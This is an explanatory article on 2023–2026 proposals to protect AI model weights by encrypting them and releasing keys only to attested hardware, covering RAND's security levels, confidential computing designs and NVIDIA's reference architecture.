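# Proposals to bind AI model weights to hardware, 2023 to 2026

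## How model weights can be bound to hardware

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who holds them, knows the architecture (the sequence of mathematical operations that uses them) and has suitable chips can run the model. Hardware binding keeps the weights encrypted so that only approved hardware can decrypt and use them. Since 2023, research institutes, chip makers, AI developers and treaty verification researchers have proposed such schemes. Some aim to stop spies and criminals from stealing the most capable models. Others would let a developer, a regulator or a group of states decide where a model may run. Most proposals build on confidential computing, a type of computer security that the large cloud providers already sell.

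### Why encryption on disk and on the network is not enough

An ordinary weight file is not tied to the machine it came from. Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, and this arithmetic gives the same results on a thief's servers as on the developer's. The thief needs software that fits the model's architecture and accelerators (the specialised processors, mostly GPUs, that do this arithmetic) with enough memory to hold the weights. The thief can then run the model without the developer's help, and the developer may never find out.

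Developers can encrypt a model's weights in storage and in transit, but an ordinary server must decrypt them to run the model. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, separates three states of data: at rest in storage, in transit over a network, and in use while a processor works on it. Disk encryption protects weights from someone who steals the drive, and network encryption protects them from someone who taps the cable. Neither protects weights in use, because the processor needs their actual values to do the arithmetic, as *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, explains. On an ordinary server, the weights therefore stay readable in memory while the model runs, and anyone who controls the operating system can copy them, such as a dishonest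 administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so in principle a model could run without its weights being decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference needs, and the Confidential Computing Consortium says that it does not by itself show that the machine carried out the right operations. Hardware binding therefore still involves decrypting the weights, but is meant to control where that happens.

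### The parts of the mechanism

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor isolated from the machine's owner, operating system and other software. The Consortium defines a TEE as giving some level of assurance that outsiders cannot read or alter the data inside or alter the code that runs there. Outsiders include system administrators, the cloud provider and people with physical access to the machine. According to *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, TEEs usually rely on an encryption engine that encrypts data before it enters memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The isolation must be built into hardware because anyone who controls a lower layer of a computer can bypass protections in a higher one. For AI, the protected boundary must also include the accelerators and the path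 the weights take to them from the main processor. Confidential computing protects data in use by processing it inside a TEE that can provide others with evidence about itself.

That account starts from a root of trust, the lowest component in the machine. Outsiders have to accept it on someone's word, usually the manufacturer's, because no component beneath it can report on it. NVIDIA writes that the factory fuses a private signing key into the silicon of its Blackwell accelerators, and that the key is never exposed to any software, firmware or host computer. A manufacturer can then issue a certificate for the matching public key, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the chip's signatures.

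The chip signs mainly a set of measurements. A measurement is a hash of a piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference vocabulary for the subject, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe how a machine takes these measurements in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system. Measurements taken at launch cover only the software present at launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of its own product, reports running into this limit. Two different programs on the same server produced the same attestation, so either could have fetched the other's secrets, and the company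 had to devise a separate identity for each program.

Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which hardware it is and which software it is running. Birkholz and colleagues call the statement "evidence", the party that appraises it the "verifier", and the party that acts on the result the "relying party". When a decryption key is at stake, the relying party is a key broker, a service that checks attestations (or has a verifier check them) and releases or refuses keys. The party that controls the broker's policy is the key holder, which decides when and where anyone may decrypt the weights.

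### Attested key release, step by step

Attested key release means handing over a decryption key only after checking the receiving hardware's attestation. The idea also applies outside frontier AI. For example, Birkholz and colleagues include the use case of a device maker that wants to hide a machine-learning model from its customers. Implementations differ in detail. The sequence below combines the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the *KBS Attestation Protocol*, an open-source specification that describes each message in the exchange.

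1. The model owner encrypts the weights under a random data key, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key under another key that stays with the broker. The broker may keep that one in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses cryptographic keys without letting them out. The encrypted weights can go into ordinary cloud storage.
2. A workload, here the program that will load and run the model, starts inside a TEE and contacts the broker. The broker sends back a challenge, an unpredictable number for one use only.
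3. Inside the TEE the workload generates a temporary pair of transport keys, of which the private half never leaves. The chip signs a statement that covers its measurements, the challenge and the public half.
4. The broker or its verifier checks that the signature leads back to a manufacturer's certificate, that no certificate in the chain has expired or been withdrawn, that the challenge is the one just sent, and that the measurements match approved values.
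5. If everything passes, the broker unwraps the data key and seals it to that one workload, by encrypting it so that only the private transport key can open it.
6. The workload opens the sealed key, reads in the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the protected boundary.

The challenge assures the broker that the chip signed its statement after the challenge was sent. This prevents replay, in which an attacker records a good statement, tampers with the machine and then presents the old statement. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state may still change just after the signature, so a fresh statement makes an undetected change less likely but doesn't rule it out. Certificate checks are also open to replay, because an attacker might save an old answer of "good" for a certificate that its issuer has since revoked. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a second one-time number,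 inside the revocation request, that guards against this.

The transport key protects against a different attack, in which the host computer forwards a genuine attestation and then tries to collect the data key for itself. The design treats the host as hostile, and all traffic between the TEE and the outside world passes through it. The attack fails because the chip's signature covers the public transport key. If the host substitutes its own key, the signature no longer matches. If it leaves the original in place, it cannot decrypt the data key it receives. To guard against the same attack, the *KBS Attestation Protocol* does not rely on ordinary web encryption alone.

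A broker must also refuse to release the key whenever a check fails or evidence is missing. The broker described in NVIDIA's *Attestation* denies by default any client that has not presented valid evidence. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists cases in which a deployment must release no key, including an altered system image, a GPU outside its confidential mode and out-of-date verification data. The appendix is a template for tests that installers should run and contains no test results.

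The protocol has two weaknesses even when every step works correctly. First, attestation shows only that approved software is running, so it is no more reliable than the approval itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code and confirm that the finished program was built from it, ideally by rebuilding it and comparing the results. They also warn that attackers could bring back a retired version with a known flaw, which would pass every check and receive the key if nobody had removed it from the approved list. Second, NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a single event at startup, which keeps it from slowing down individual requests. A broker that later withdraws approval can block the next start, but the copy already in memory keeps running unless the design requires it to be attested again.

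### A one-terabyte file and a 32-byte key

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has a weight file of 10¹² bytes, or 1 TB. This is a realistic size, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. Encryption leaves the file's size practically unchanged, but the 256-bit data key that decrypts it is 32 bytes, about 31 billion times smaller. Sending the file over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. The key fits in a single network packet and can be written down as 64 hexadecimal characters.

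A thief with only the encrypted file has 1 TB of data that looks random. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or roughly 10⁷⁷, and a machine trying 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. But the thief can store the file and wait for a way to decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "harvest now, decrypt later" and list a future breach of the key service, advances in codebreaking and quantum computers as developments that could make it work. The broker's messages may be easier to attack than the file. The *KBS Attestation Protocol* uses RSA or elliptic-curve transport keys, which a large quantum computer could break far more easily than a 256-bit data key, so a thief also has reason to record the sealed key on its way to the workload.

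A thief who steals only the key cannot use it without the encrypted weights. That thief is still better placed than one who has only the encrypted file, because the scheme allows the file to be kept in less secure storage. Limits on outgoing traffic might stop a terabyte of weights from leaving, but they would not stop a 32-byte key. An owner who notices the theft can re-encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the old copies, but this works only if nobody has already taken one.

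A thief who has both the encrypted weights and the key can decrypt the weights once and then use them on any suitable machine. The broker can't control that decrypted copy, even by revoking certificates, changing keys or tightening the policy. The same is true if the thief steals neither but manages to read the decrypted weights out of a TEE while the model is running.

### What weight binding is not

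Chip licensing uses some of the same parts as weight binding, but it controls the use of the processor rather than of a particular model. A licensed chip would stop or slow down unless it held a valid licence from its maker or a regulator, whatever model its owner wanted to run. Weight binding withholds the key to one model and leaves the chip free to run anything else. If an unencrypted copy of the weights leaked, licensing could still keep an unlicensed chip from running it, but weight binding could not. However, licensing a chip does not stop the licence holder from copying unprotected weights from its memory.

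Protecting users' prompts is also a separate aim, although it relies on the same TEEs. The user's software verifies the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, whereas in weight binding the model owner's broker verifies the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two aims as independent, and a system may meet either or both. A company can run a service in which only the user can read the conversations, yet keep the model weights unencrypted on its own disks. A service offered as "confidential AI" may therefore protect only the conversations.

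### Which attacker, whose key, which chips

Proposals that share this mechanism can differ a great deal in what they achieve, and most of the difference comes down to three questions.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's threat model for trusted execution environments (TEEs) covers software attacks and simple physical ones, such as listening in on the connections between chips. It excludes long, invasive work on the chip itself, for example with an electron microscope, and tampering at the chip factory. The Consortium's stated aim is to make theft not "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that states may judge this differently. RAND's guide repeats a company's claim that such enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which goes well beyond what the industry's own threat model supports. Power use or timing can also reveal a secret that the TEE never discloses directly,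 and the Consortium makes chip makers and programmers jointly responsible for preventing these side-channel leaks. RAND's five-level scale of attackers, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, can be used to describe which attackers a given design stops.

If the model owner keeps its keys in a cloud provider's key service, Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, an intruder who takes over the owner's administrator account can decrypt the weights with a simple edit to the release policy, without touching a TEE. Running the broker on the owner's own machines or inside a TEE prevents this but is harder to engineer. The protocol doesn't require the key holder to be the developer, so it could also be a regulator, or several governments that must all agree. The chip maker has influence even when it holds no key to the weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* shows that the company supplies the approved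 measurements for its products, a service that verifies the evidence, and another that reports on revoked certificates.

A manufacturer's certificate shows that a chip is genuine, but a thief can buy a genuine chip and take it to a laboratory. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise against treating the certificate as sufficient authorisation where only particular devices should qualify, and describe verifiers that accept only named devices. Schemes also differ in the chip coverage they need, meaning the share of relevant accelerators that have the required security functions and take part in the scheme. A developer protecting its own model needs coverage only of the machines on which it chooses to run the model, whereas a rule meant to hold for every developer needs coverage of nearly all the accelerators that could run such a model, including those already sold without the necessary functions.

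## RAND's attacker levels and its 2023–2024 recommendations

RAND (2024) set out its scales of attackers and defences in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott. An interim report by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur, Alstott and Jason Matheny came out in 2023. RAND announced the final version in a newsletter of 30 May 2024, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*. Lahav worked at Pattern Labs, which later published a confidential inference design with Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, a 2023 White House executive order required developers of certain powerful models to document who held the weights and how they protected them.

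RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them gets the result of training without paying for it. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, whereas running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Weights are also easier to guard than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. The weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read them. The analysis leaves out models whose developers have published the weights, since guarding a copy is then pointless.

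The main evidence comes from interviews with 32 experts (the concluding chapter says 31). They included 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six government national security specialists, and six prominent figures from the security industry. The team also searched public records for real attacks. It did not test its recommended defences on a working system, so the levels rest on expert judgment, which the team checked against documented attacks where it could.

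### Five classes of attacker, five levels of defence

Operational capacity (OC) classes describe the operations that attackers can mount: the number of people, their skill, the time and budget they have, and their starting position. Each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. The security level (SL) with the same number describes a system that should withstand attackers in that class.

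| Level | Operational capacity: the attacker | Security level: the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur: one person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access | Can likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional opportunist: one broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal attack infrastructure | Can likely stop most professional attempts that are untargeted or of moderate effort |
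| 3 | Crime syndicate: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, major attack infrastructure. Also insiders, who have fewer resources but better access | Can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber institution: 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | Can likely stop most such operations |
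| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions: 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

The same government can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the few operations that those nations care about most. Whether a developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends partly on how much a state wants the developer's model. RAND also defines SL5 more weakly than the other levels, because it requires only a plausible claim of protection.

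Syndicates and insiders share a row because defending against either costs about as much, although the defences only partly overlap.

RAND gives each security level a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum for that level. The lists are cumulative, and RAND offers them as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer must hold even if all the others have failed completely. RAND asks for this many layers because capable attackers have zero-days, software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, and may use several at once.

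### Thirty-eight attack vectors

RAND lists about 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, hard-to-get access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND looked for evidence that each vector had been used in the real world. Where there was none, it included the vector if several experts testified to undisclosed cases, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely.

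RAND then scored how likely each attacker class was to succeed with each vector, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance) to 5 (more than 80 percent). It assumed the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. Bribery scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Getting an agent hired by the company scored 1 up to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. RAND generally placed a defence against a particular vector in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. Eight vectors scored above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never consider them.

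The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND expected its assessments to err on the low side, if anything. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would understate the threat.

### Confidential computing as an urgent priority

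The summary of RAND (2024) lists eight urgent priorities for frontier AI developers. It describes them as critical but not yet fully implemented, and says most are feasible within about a year if developers prioritise them. Seven are a security plan, fewer and better monitored copies of the weights, fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, insider threat programmes, several layers of defence, and realistic attack exercises by outside specialists. The eighth is confidential computing, which protects the weights during use. RAND describes it as harder to implement than the others but backed by "a strong consensus in industry".

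RAND's benchmarks first require confidential computing at SL4, with the qualification "when available". At SL1, developers must encrypt weights in storage and on untrusted networks. At SL2, they need stronger encryption in storage and a system for managing the keys. At SL3, even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly and must work through restricted software or on an isolated network. None of these three levels requires protection against someone who can read the memory of the machine running the model. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points.

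Appendix B of the report sets three conditions:

1. The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
2. The TEE must itself generate the key that encrypts the weights, and the key must stay inside it.
3. The TEE must run only signed code that has been specified in advance and audited. This code decrypts the weights, runs inference and sends out the model's response. It must be unable to send out the weights, the key or anything else that is not direct output of the model.

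RAND reported that no GPU met the first condition in mid-2024. A footnote cites NVIDIA's 2023 description of confidential computing on its H100 accelerator. RAND included the measure in the SL4 list because the experts agreed so strongly that it was important, but warned that the GPU versions might not be ready for production.

Read literally, the second condition is stricter than attested key release, in which a broker hands out the owner's data key. A key that exists only inside one TEE can't decrypt the weights on another machine, so a developer with thousands of accelerators would need a separately encrypted copy for each TEE, or a safe way for TEEs to pass the key among themselves. RAND does not explain how this would work, and its three conditions mention neither remote attestation nor a key broker. They specify how an enclosure for weights should behave, but not how its owner would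 decide which machines may have the key.

The third condition does not specify who signs the code. If the developer does, an intruder or a bribed employee could try to get a malicious version signed. Elsewhere in the benchmarks, SL3 requires at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and SL4 adds a waiting period (for example, 24 hours) for changes to the code that handles weights, so that more people have a chance to object.

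SL4 also calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave the protected installation, to perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. A thief would need two decades to get the whole file out, although RAND warns that a compressed or partial copy could also be useful. A 32-byte key is small enough to get out despite the limit, so it must never leave the TEE. The limit also restricts legitimate output to a few hundred tokens of text per second, so a popular service would need many such installations. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to normal work.

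A developer needs more than a cloud provider's confidential computing to reach SL4. The benchmark requires at least a separate room for the organisation's hardware, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its isolation requirements, though a more specialised service might.

### A hardware security module for model weights

The second hardware recommendation is on a separate list of efforts that would help secure future models against the most capable attackers. RAND proposes developing hardware that secures the weights while providing an interface for inference, analogous to hardware security modules in cryptography. The other two examples on the list are physical limits on bandwidth and completely isolated networks for training and research. RAND wrote that measures of this kind might take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and deploy, which from 2024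 would mean about 2029. That estimate covers the whole set of measures, not the device specifically.

The analogy is to how root certificate authorities, the organisations at the top of the internet's system for proving identity, protect their private keys. The proposed device would protect the weights as an HSM protects a key, taking in prompts and returning answers without releasing the weights. RAND considered this far more robust than its other recommendations because the device would allow access to the weights only through a few fixed operations, would better withstand physical attack, and seemed less exposed to configuration mistakes.

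At SL5, developers must keep every copy of the weights either on a completely isolated network or in such a device. The device differs from SL4 confidential computing in several ways. The weights themselves, not only the key, stay exclusively inside the TEE. The device may support fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) as well as inference, but only with restrictions that prevent a user from working out the weights over the device's lifetime. The hardware must enforce these restrictions so that malicious code cannot bypass them merely by having a valid signature. A tamperproof enclosure surrounds everything. RAND cites "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic modules, for the enclosure, but that standard has only four levels. The error leaves the intended strength unclear. RAND adds that the standard may not be sufficient and recommends asking national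 security agencies for guidance.

RAND expected all production use at SL5 to run on these devices, including public services and copies installed at customers' sites. If training a model inside them wasn't feasible, the developer would train it on an isolated network and load the weights into the devices there. No other storage device holding the weights could leave that network.

RAND knew of no existing implementation. An ordinary HSM protects keys of a few dozen or a few hundred bytes, whereas the new device would have to hold up to terabytes and exchange data quickly with many other such devices. Open questions included how far owners could change the model's architecture, whether one device could copy weights to another when demand rose, and how to stop users from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers. RAND says that it kept solutions needing novel research out of the SL5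 benchmark, but these questions suggest that the device was at least close to needing such research. Later proposals, including the secure weight module and the SL5 Standard, try to specify the idea in more detail.

### Attacks that need other defences

Both measures work best against attackers who take over the computer around the protected hardware. Someone who exploits a software flaw, steals an administrator's password or already works as an administrator would find only encrypted weights. They protect against much of the first four categories of attack vectors, provided that the code inside the TEE has no exploitable flaw. Stealing the machine also becomes less useful, but only if the TEE can withstand laboratory attacks. RAND's examples of physical attacks include recovering encryption keys from memory chips and disturbing a processor with a laser.

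Neither measure protects an unencrypted copy of the weights stored elsewhere in the company. RAND gives such a copy as an example of how a thief could succeed despite otherwise comprehensive security, and lists centralising all copies among its urgent priorities.

In model extraction, an attacker works out the weights from the model's answers, and in distillation, the attacker trains another model to imitate those answers. Both attacks use the service's legitimate interface, and RAND says the HSM-like device does not prevent misuse of such interfaces. Against these attacks, RAND relies on query limits, monitoring and small random changes to outputs, but it considers such AI-specific defences less reliable than most of the others.

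Attackers can also still exploit side channels such as timing and electromagnetic emissions, and researchers had already demonstrated such attacks on GPUs. The SL5 benchmark requires adding noise and time delays to outside connections and making inference take the same time whatever the values of the weights.

Supply chain attacks could compromise the protected hardware before the developer receives it. The SL4 benchmark requires developers to audit the source code of all hardware on their devices. RAND called network cards and GPUs "a particularly large gap", so the component meant to protect the weights was among the hardest for outsiders to check.

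Bribery and extortion become less effective when no employee can read the weights, but attackers can still target the people who approve code or authorise copies. The benchmarks address this risk with background checks, approval by several people and, at SL5, personal protection. RAND also assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. It expects developers to have a significantly harder time if their own country's intelligence services are willing to use force at home.

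### Disagreement about state attackers

Experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, and their differences over SL3 were mostly about details. They disagreed about whether the SL4 and SL5 defences would work at all. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. Their estimates varied especially widely for side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days. Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, but others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

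The experts agreed that confidential computing, if implemented correctly, would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. They did not agree that it would keep out a determined state.

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. In the summary, RAND states that nobody could then protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. The chapter on security levels limits this claim to defences built from off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles. Both versions apply to ordinary commercial models, because developers sell access to them over the internet.

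These judgments date from 2024. RAND's revision that June only added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and expanded the appendix on attack vectors. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapted the framework to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. It lists 44 attack vectors and matches five new security levels to five levels of attacker. Its main defence is to divide knowledge among people and systems, because a person can reveal an insight in a short conversation, which encryption on a chip cannot prevent. RAND returned to the engineering problem of protecting weights in a 2026 data-centre design.

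## Releasing decryption keys to attested commercial accelerators

RAND's conditions for confidential computing did not cover how an owner would decide which machines may decrypt the weights. Four publications between November 2023 and September 2026 address this for processors and accelerators that anyone can buy. The earliest describes a working demonstration with a small model on an ordinary server processor, and the latest is a draft standard for releasing keys to customer-owned machines.

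### A leased model in a processor enclave

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Its *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) came out of a project with the start-up Mithril Security. The paper describes a scenario in which a custodian owns a powerful model and a borrower wants to run the model on its own servers. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights, and wants reliable reports of the borrower's usage and an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove. The Institute suggests that the United States could lease models to allied countries on these terms.

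Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* explains how the resulting software, AIGovTool, works. It runs on an Intel Xeon processor with SGX, Intel's technology for isolating a program in an enclave (another word for a TEE). The borrower starts an enclave that contains no model. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and attests to its code and memory protection, and the two agree on an encryption key for their connection. The custodian then sends the model over that connection, and only the enclave can decrypt it.

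AIGovTool has to send the whole model to each newly started enclave, whereas most later designs leave the encrypted weights in ordinary storage and send only a small key. This adds little delay in the demonstration, which uses COVIDNet, a small model that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Sending a 1 TB model over a one-gigabit-per-second line would take hours per server.

The custodian keeps control after the model has arrived. It gives each user a budget of requests, and before every inference the enclave checks with the custodian's server that some of the budget remains. A user who runs out must ask the custodian for more. The server also works as an off-switch, because if the custodian turns it off, the enclave gets no approval and refuses all further requests. The custodian can therefore stop the use of weights already in memory, which attestation at startup alone does not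 allow. It doesn't have to get a stop command through to a machine that someone else controls. However, every answer depends on the custodian's server and the network, so an outage would also cut off honest users. A count of requests is also only a rough measure of computing, since one request may need far more work than another.

The Institute did not present the software as ready for use, because Intel processors made it too slow and "specific hardware attacks" still needed countermeasures. It noted that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already had suitable security features, but that few projects had used such hardware for AI governance. Mithril has since stopped maintaining BlindAI, the framework on which AIGovTool was built, in favour of a successor that supports GPUs.

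### What OpenAI wanted from GPUs

OpenAI's post *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (3 May 2024) proposes six security measures, the first of which is trusted computing for AI accelerators. OpenAI argues that older ways of guarding digital secrets do not suit model weights. A root certificate authority or the owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can keep a key offline permanently. But a model is useful mainly while it is online and answering requests, and researchers need the weights on their own machines to develop the next model. Secure hardware can already protect a cryptographic key that is online, but it allows only a limited set of operations.

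OpenAI hoped that GPUs would gain three properties:

- A GPU can prove that it is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
- Weights stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, so that an intruder on the host computer or in the storage system finds nothing readable.
- Each GPU has its own cryptographic identity, so that an owner can encrypt weights for one particular GPU or for a group of them.

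Encrypting weights only for the GPUs of authorised parties goes further than AIGovTool, whose custodian checks the type of enclave and the code it runs. A thief who bought a genuine chip could not use it to decrypt weights encrypted this way.

OpenAI's post does not give a protocol for this or specify who would keep the list of authorised GPUs. Confidential computing for GPUs was only just reaching the market and needed investment before it could handle many large models. Confidential computing on ordinary processors had already had vulnerabilities, and OpenAI did not expect the GPU versions to be flawless. The company wrote of the technology that "its success is far from given", and wanted its other security measures to hold if this one failed. Those measures include running the most sensitive workloads cut off from the internet, two-person rules in data centres, and research into remote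 switches that could isolate a site or wipe its data after a suspected break-in.

### Preparing the weights

The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic provides much of the engineering detail that OpenAI's post lacked. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, says the paper goes beyond the "brief directions" in RAND's report. A developer could use the design to run a model without sharing the weights, whether at a cloud provider, at a smaller site close to users, or on a customer's premises. The design also treats the model's architecture as secret and encrypts it along with the weights.

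Provisioning, the preparation of a finished model for protected use, starts with encrypting the model through a key management service. Anyone who wants to decrypt it then needs permission under the service's policy, but does not need to know the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but the provider has physical and network access to it and could bypass the policy. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer must then secure a connection across an outside network and write its own code for checking attestations. An error in that code could let a malicious program pass the check. The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, where the key is generated and stays. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring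 this option.

That option is awkward on some existing enclaves because they have no permanent storage. As a workaround, the paper suggests holding the key in the encrypted memory of an enclave that never shuts down. A power cut would presumably erase the key, so the developer would need another protected way to recover the weights. The paper also leaves open how large numbers of enclaves would share a key, a gap it shares with RAND's conditions.

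For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an approved program needs to load the weights. They also recommend that the service log every decryption. They advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, because anyone who stole the key could decrypt them all. Ciphers also have limits on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and weight files are large enough for those limits to matter in practice.

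Training leaves behind a readable copy of the weights, even if the developer encrypts the finished model. The developer can harden the training servers and destroy that copy once the encrypted version exists, or it can train the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there, so that even its own staff never have direct access to them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think training in a TEE may suit models that need SL4 or SL5. Their own design covers only inference, not training or the rest of the model's lifecycle, and they warn that an insecure backup could defeat it.

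### The program that loads them

On each server, the service provider's ordinary programs start the enclave and carry its traffic. The enclave's only connection is a tunnel to these programs.

The program inside the enclave is a general-purpose loader that fetches an encrypted model, obtains the key, decrypts the model and runs it. The loader contains no part of the model and none of the model owner's secrets, because its program file is not encrypted and anyone with a copy could reverse-engineer it. The same loader can run many models and may rarely need to change, so reviewers do not have to examine a new program for every model release.

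The loader must read the weights, so an exploitable bug in it could expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about bugs in the code that reads model files and prompts, and in the code that talks to outside services, which a hostile host can impersonate. They also warn about debug mode, which lets people outside the enclave watch what happens inside. A key service that gives keys to an enclave in debug mode would probably also give them to a program outside any TEE.

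### Bringing the accelerator inside the boundary

AIGovTool's protected boundary ends at the main processor. Large models run on accelerators, which are separate devices, so the weights have to leave that boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe four arrangements for handling this.

| Arrangement | How the weights reach the accelerator | What the owner has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| TEE on the accelerator only | Encrypted all the way; the host forwards data that it cannot read | The accelerator's own isolation, attestation and decryption |
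| One TEE on the processor and one on the accelerator | The processor's TEE decrypts them, then encrypts them again for the accelerator | Both TEEs and the encrypted channel between them |
| TEE on the processor, with sole access to an accelerator | Unencrypted | Hardware rules that keep every other program away from the accelerator |
| A whole virtual machine as the TEE, with an accelerator attached | Unencrypted | The same separation, plus the operating system inside the virtual machine |

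The last two arrangements work with accelerators that lack confidential computing features, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". All four arrangements also require disabling the accelerator's debugging tools and performance counters, which could otherwise reveal what it is processing.

OpenAI wants weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, which, read strictly, requires a TEE on the accelerator alone. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design with two TEEs. The key broker sends the key to a protected virtual machine on the main processor, where the model is readable before it goes to the GPU. A whole virtual machine exposes more to attack than a single small program, so NVIDIA strips its operating system down to a minimum.

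The GPU contributes a report on itself, signed with the key that NVIDIA fused into it during manufacture. The verifier compares the report with reference measurements, a list of known-good values. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Manifest* illustrates such a list with the company's network cards. The list for the ConnectX-7 card has a 64-byte hash for each of four levels of boot firmware and includes only measurements that affect the device's security.

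For a complete server, the evidence combines the GPU's report with measurements from the processor's AMD or Intel TEE. Both are needed because the GPU's report does not establish that the program sending data to the GPU is the approved one, nor do the processor's measurements establish that the GPU is running genuine firmware in its protected mode. In NVIDIA's reference design, the service that evaluates the evidence can pass the specialised parts to the chip makers' verification services. An owner who uses that option depends on those services being available and accurate whenever a machine needs the key. Once all the evidence passes, the virtual machine receives a token that it exchanges for the key.

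The largest models need several accelerators, which exchange data about the model and the prompts. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic excludes the security of links between accelerators and treats the accelerator as a single device. NVIDIA's HGX B200 and HGX B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them. A model spread over more than eight GPUs would also send data over a wider network, and NVIDIA's reference design leaves applications to secure their own network connections.

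Scaling to clusters of accelerators was still an open problem in 2025. In *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads*, a talk at that year's USENIX Security conference, Egan said that clusters needed more work from security experts on secure links, device memory, and efficient ways of handling attestation and keys. Egan added that chip makers and cloud providers were developing the protocols with limited input from the wider security community.

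### Who approves the code

The loader handles secrets that belong to parties with different interests. A developer has reason to fear that a service provider will add code that copies the weights, while the provider and its customers have reason to fear that the developer will add code that records their prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that if any one party controls the build, the others can't be sure their secrets are protected. They propose that the developer and the provider either own the source code jointly or publish it so that customers can inspect it too.

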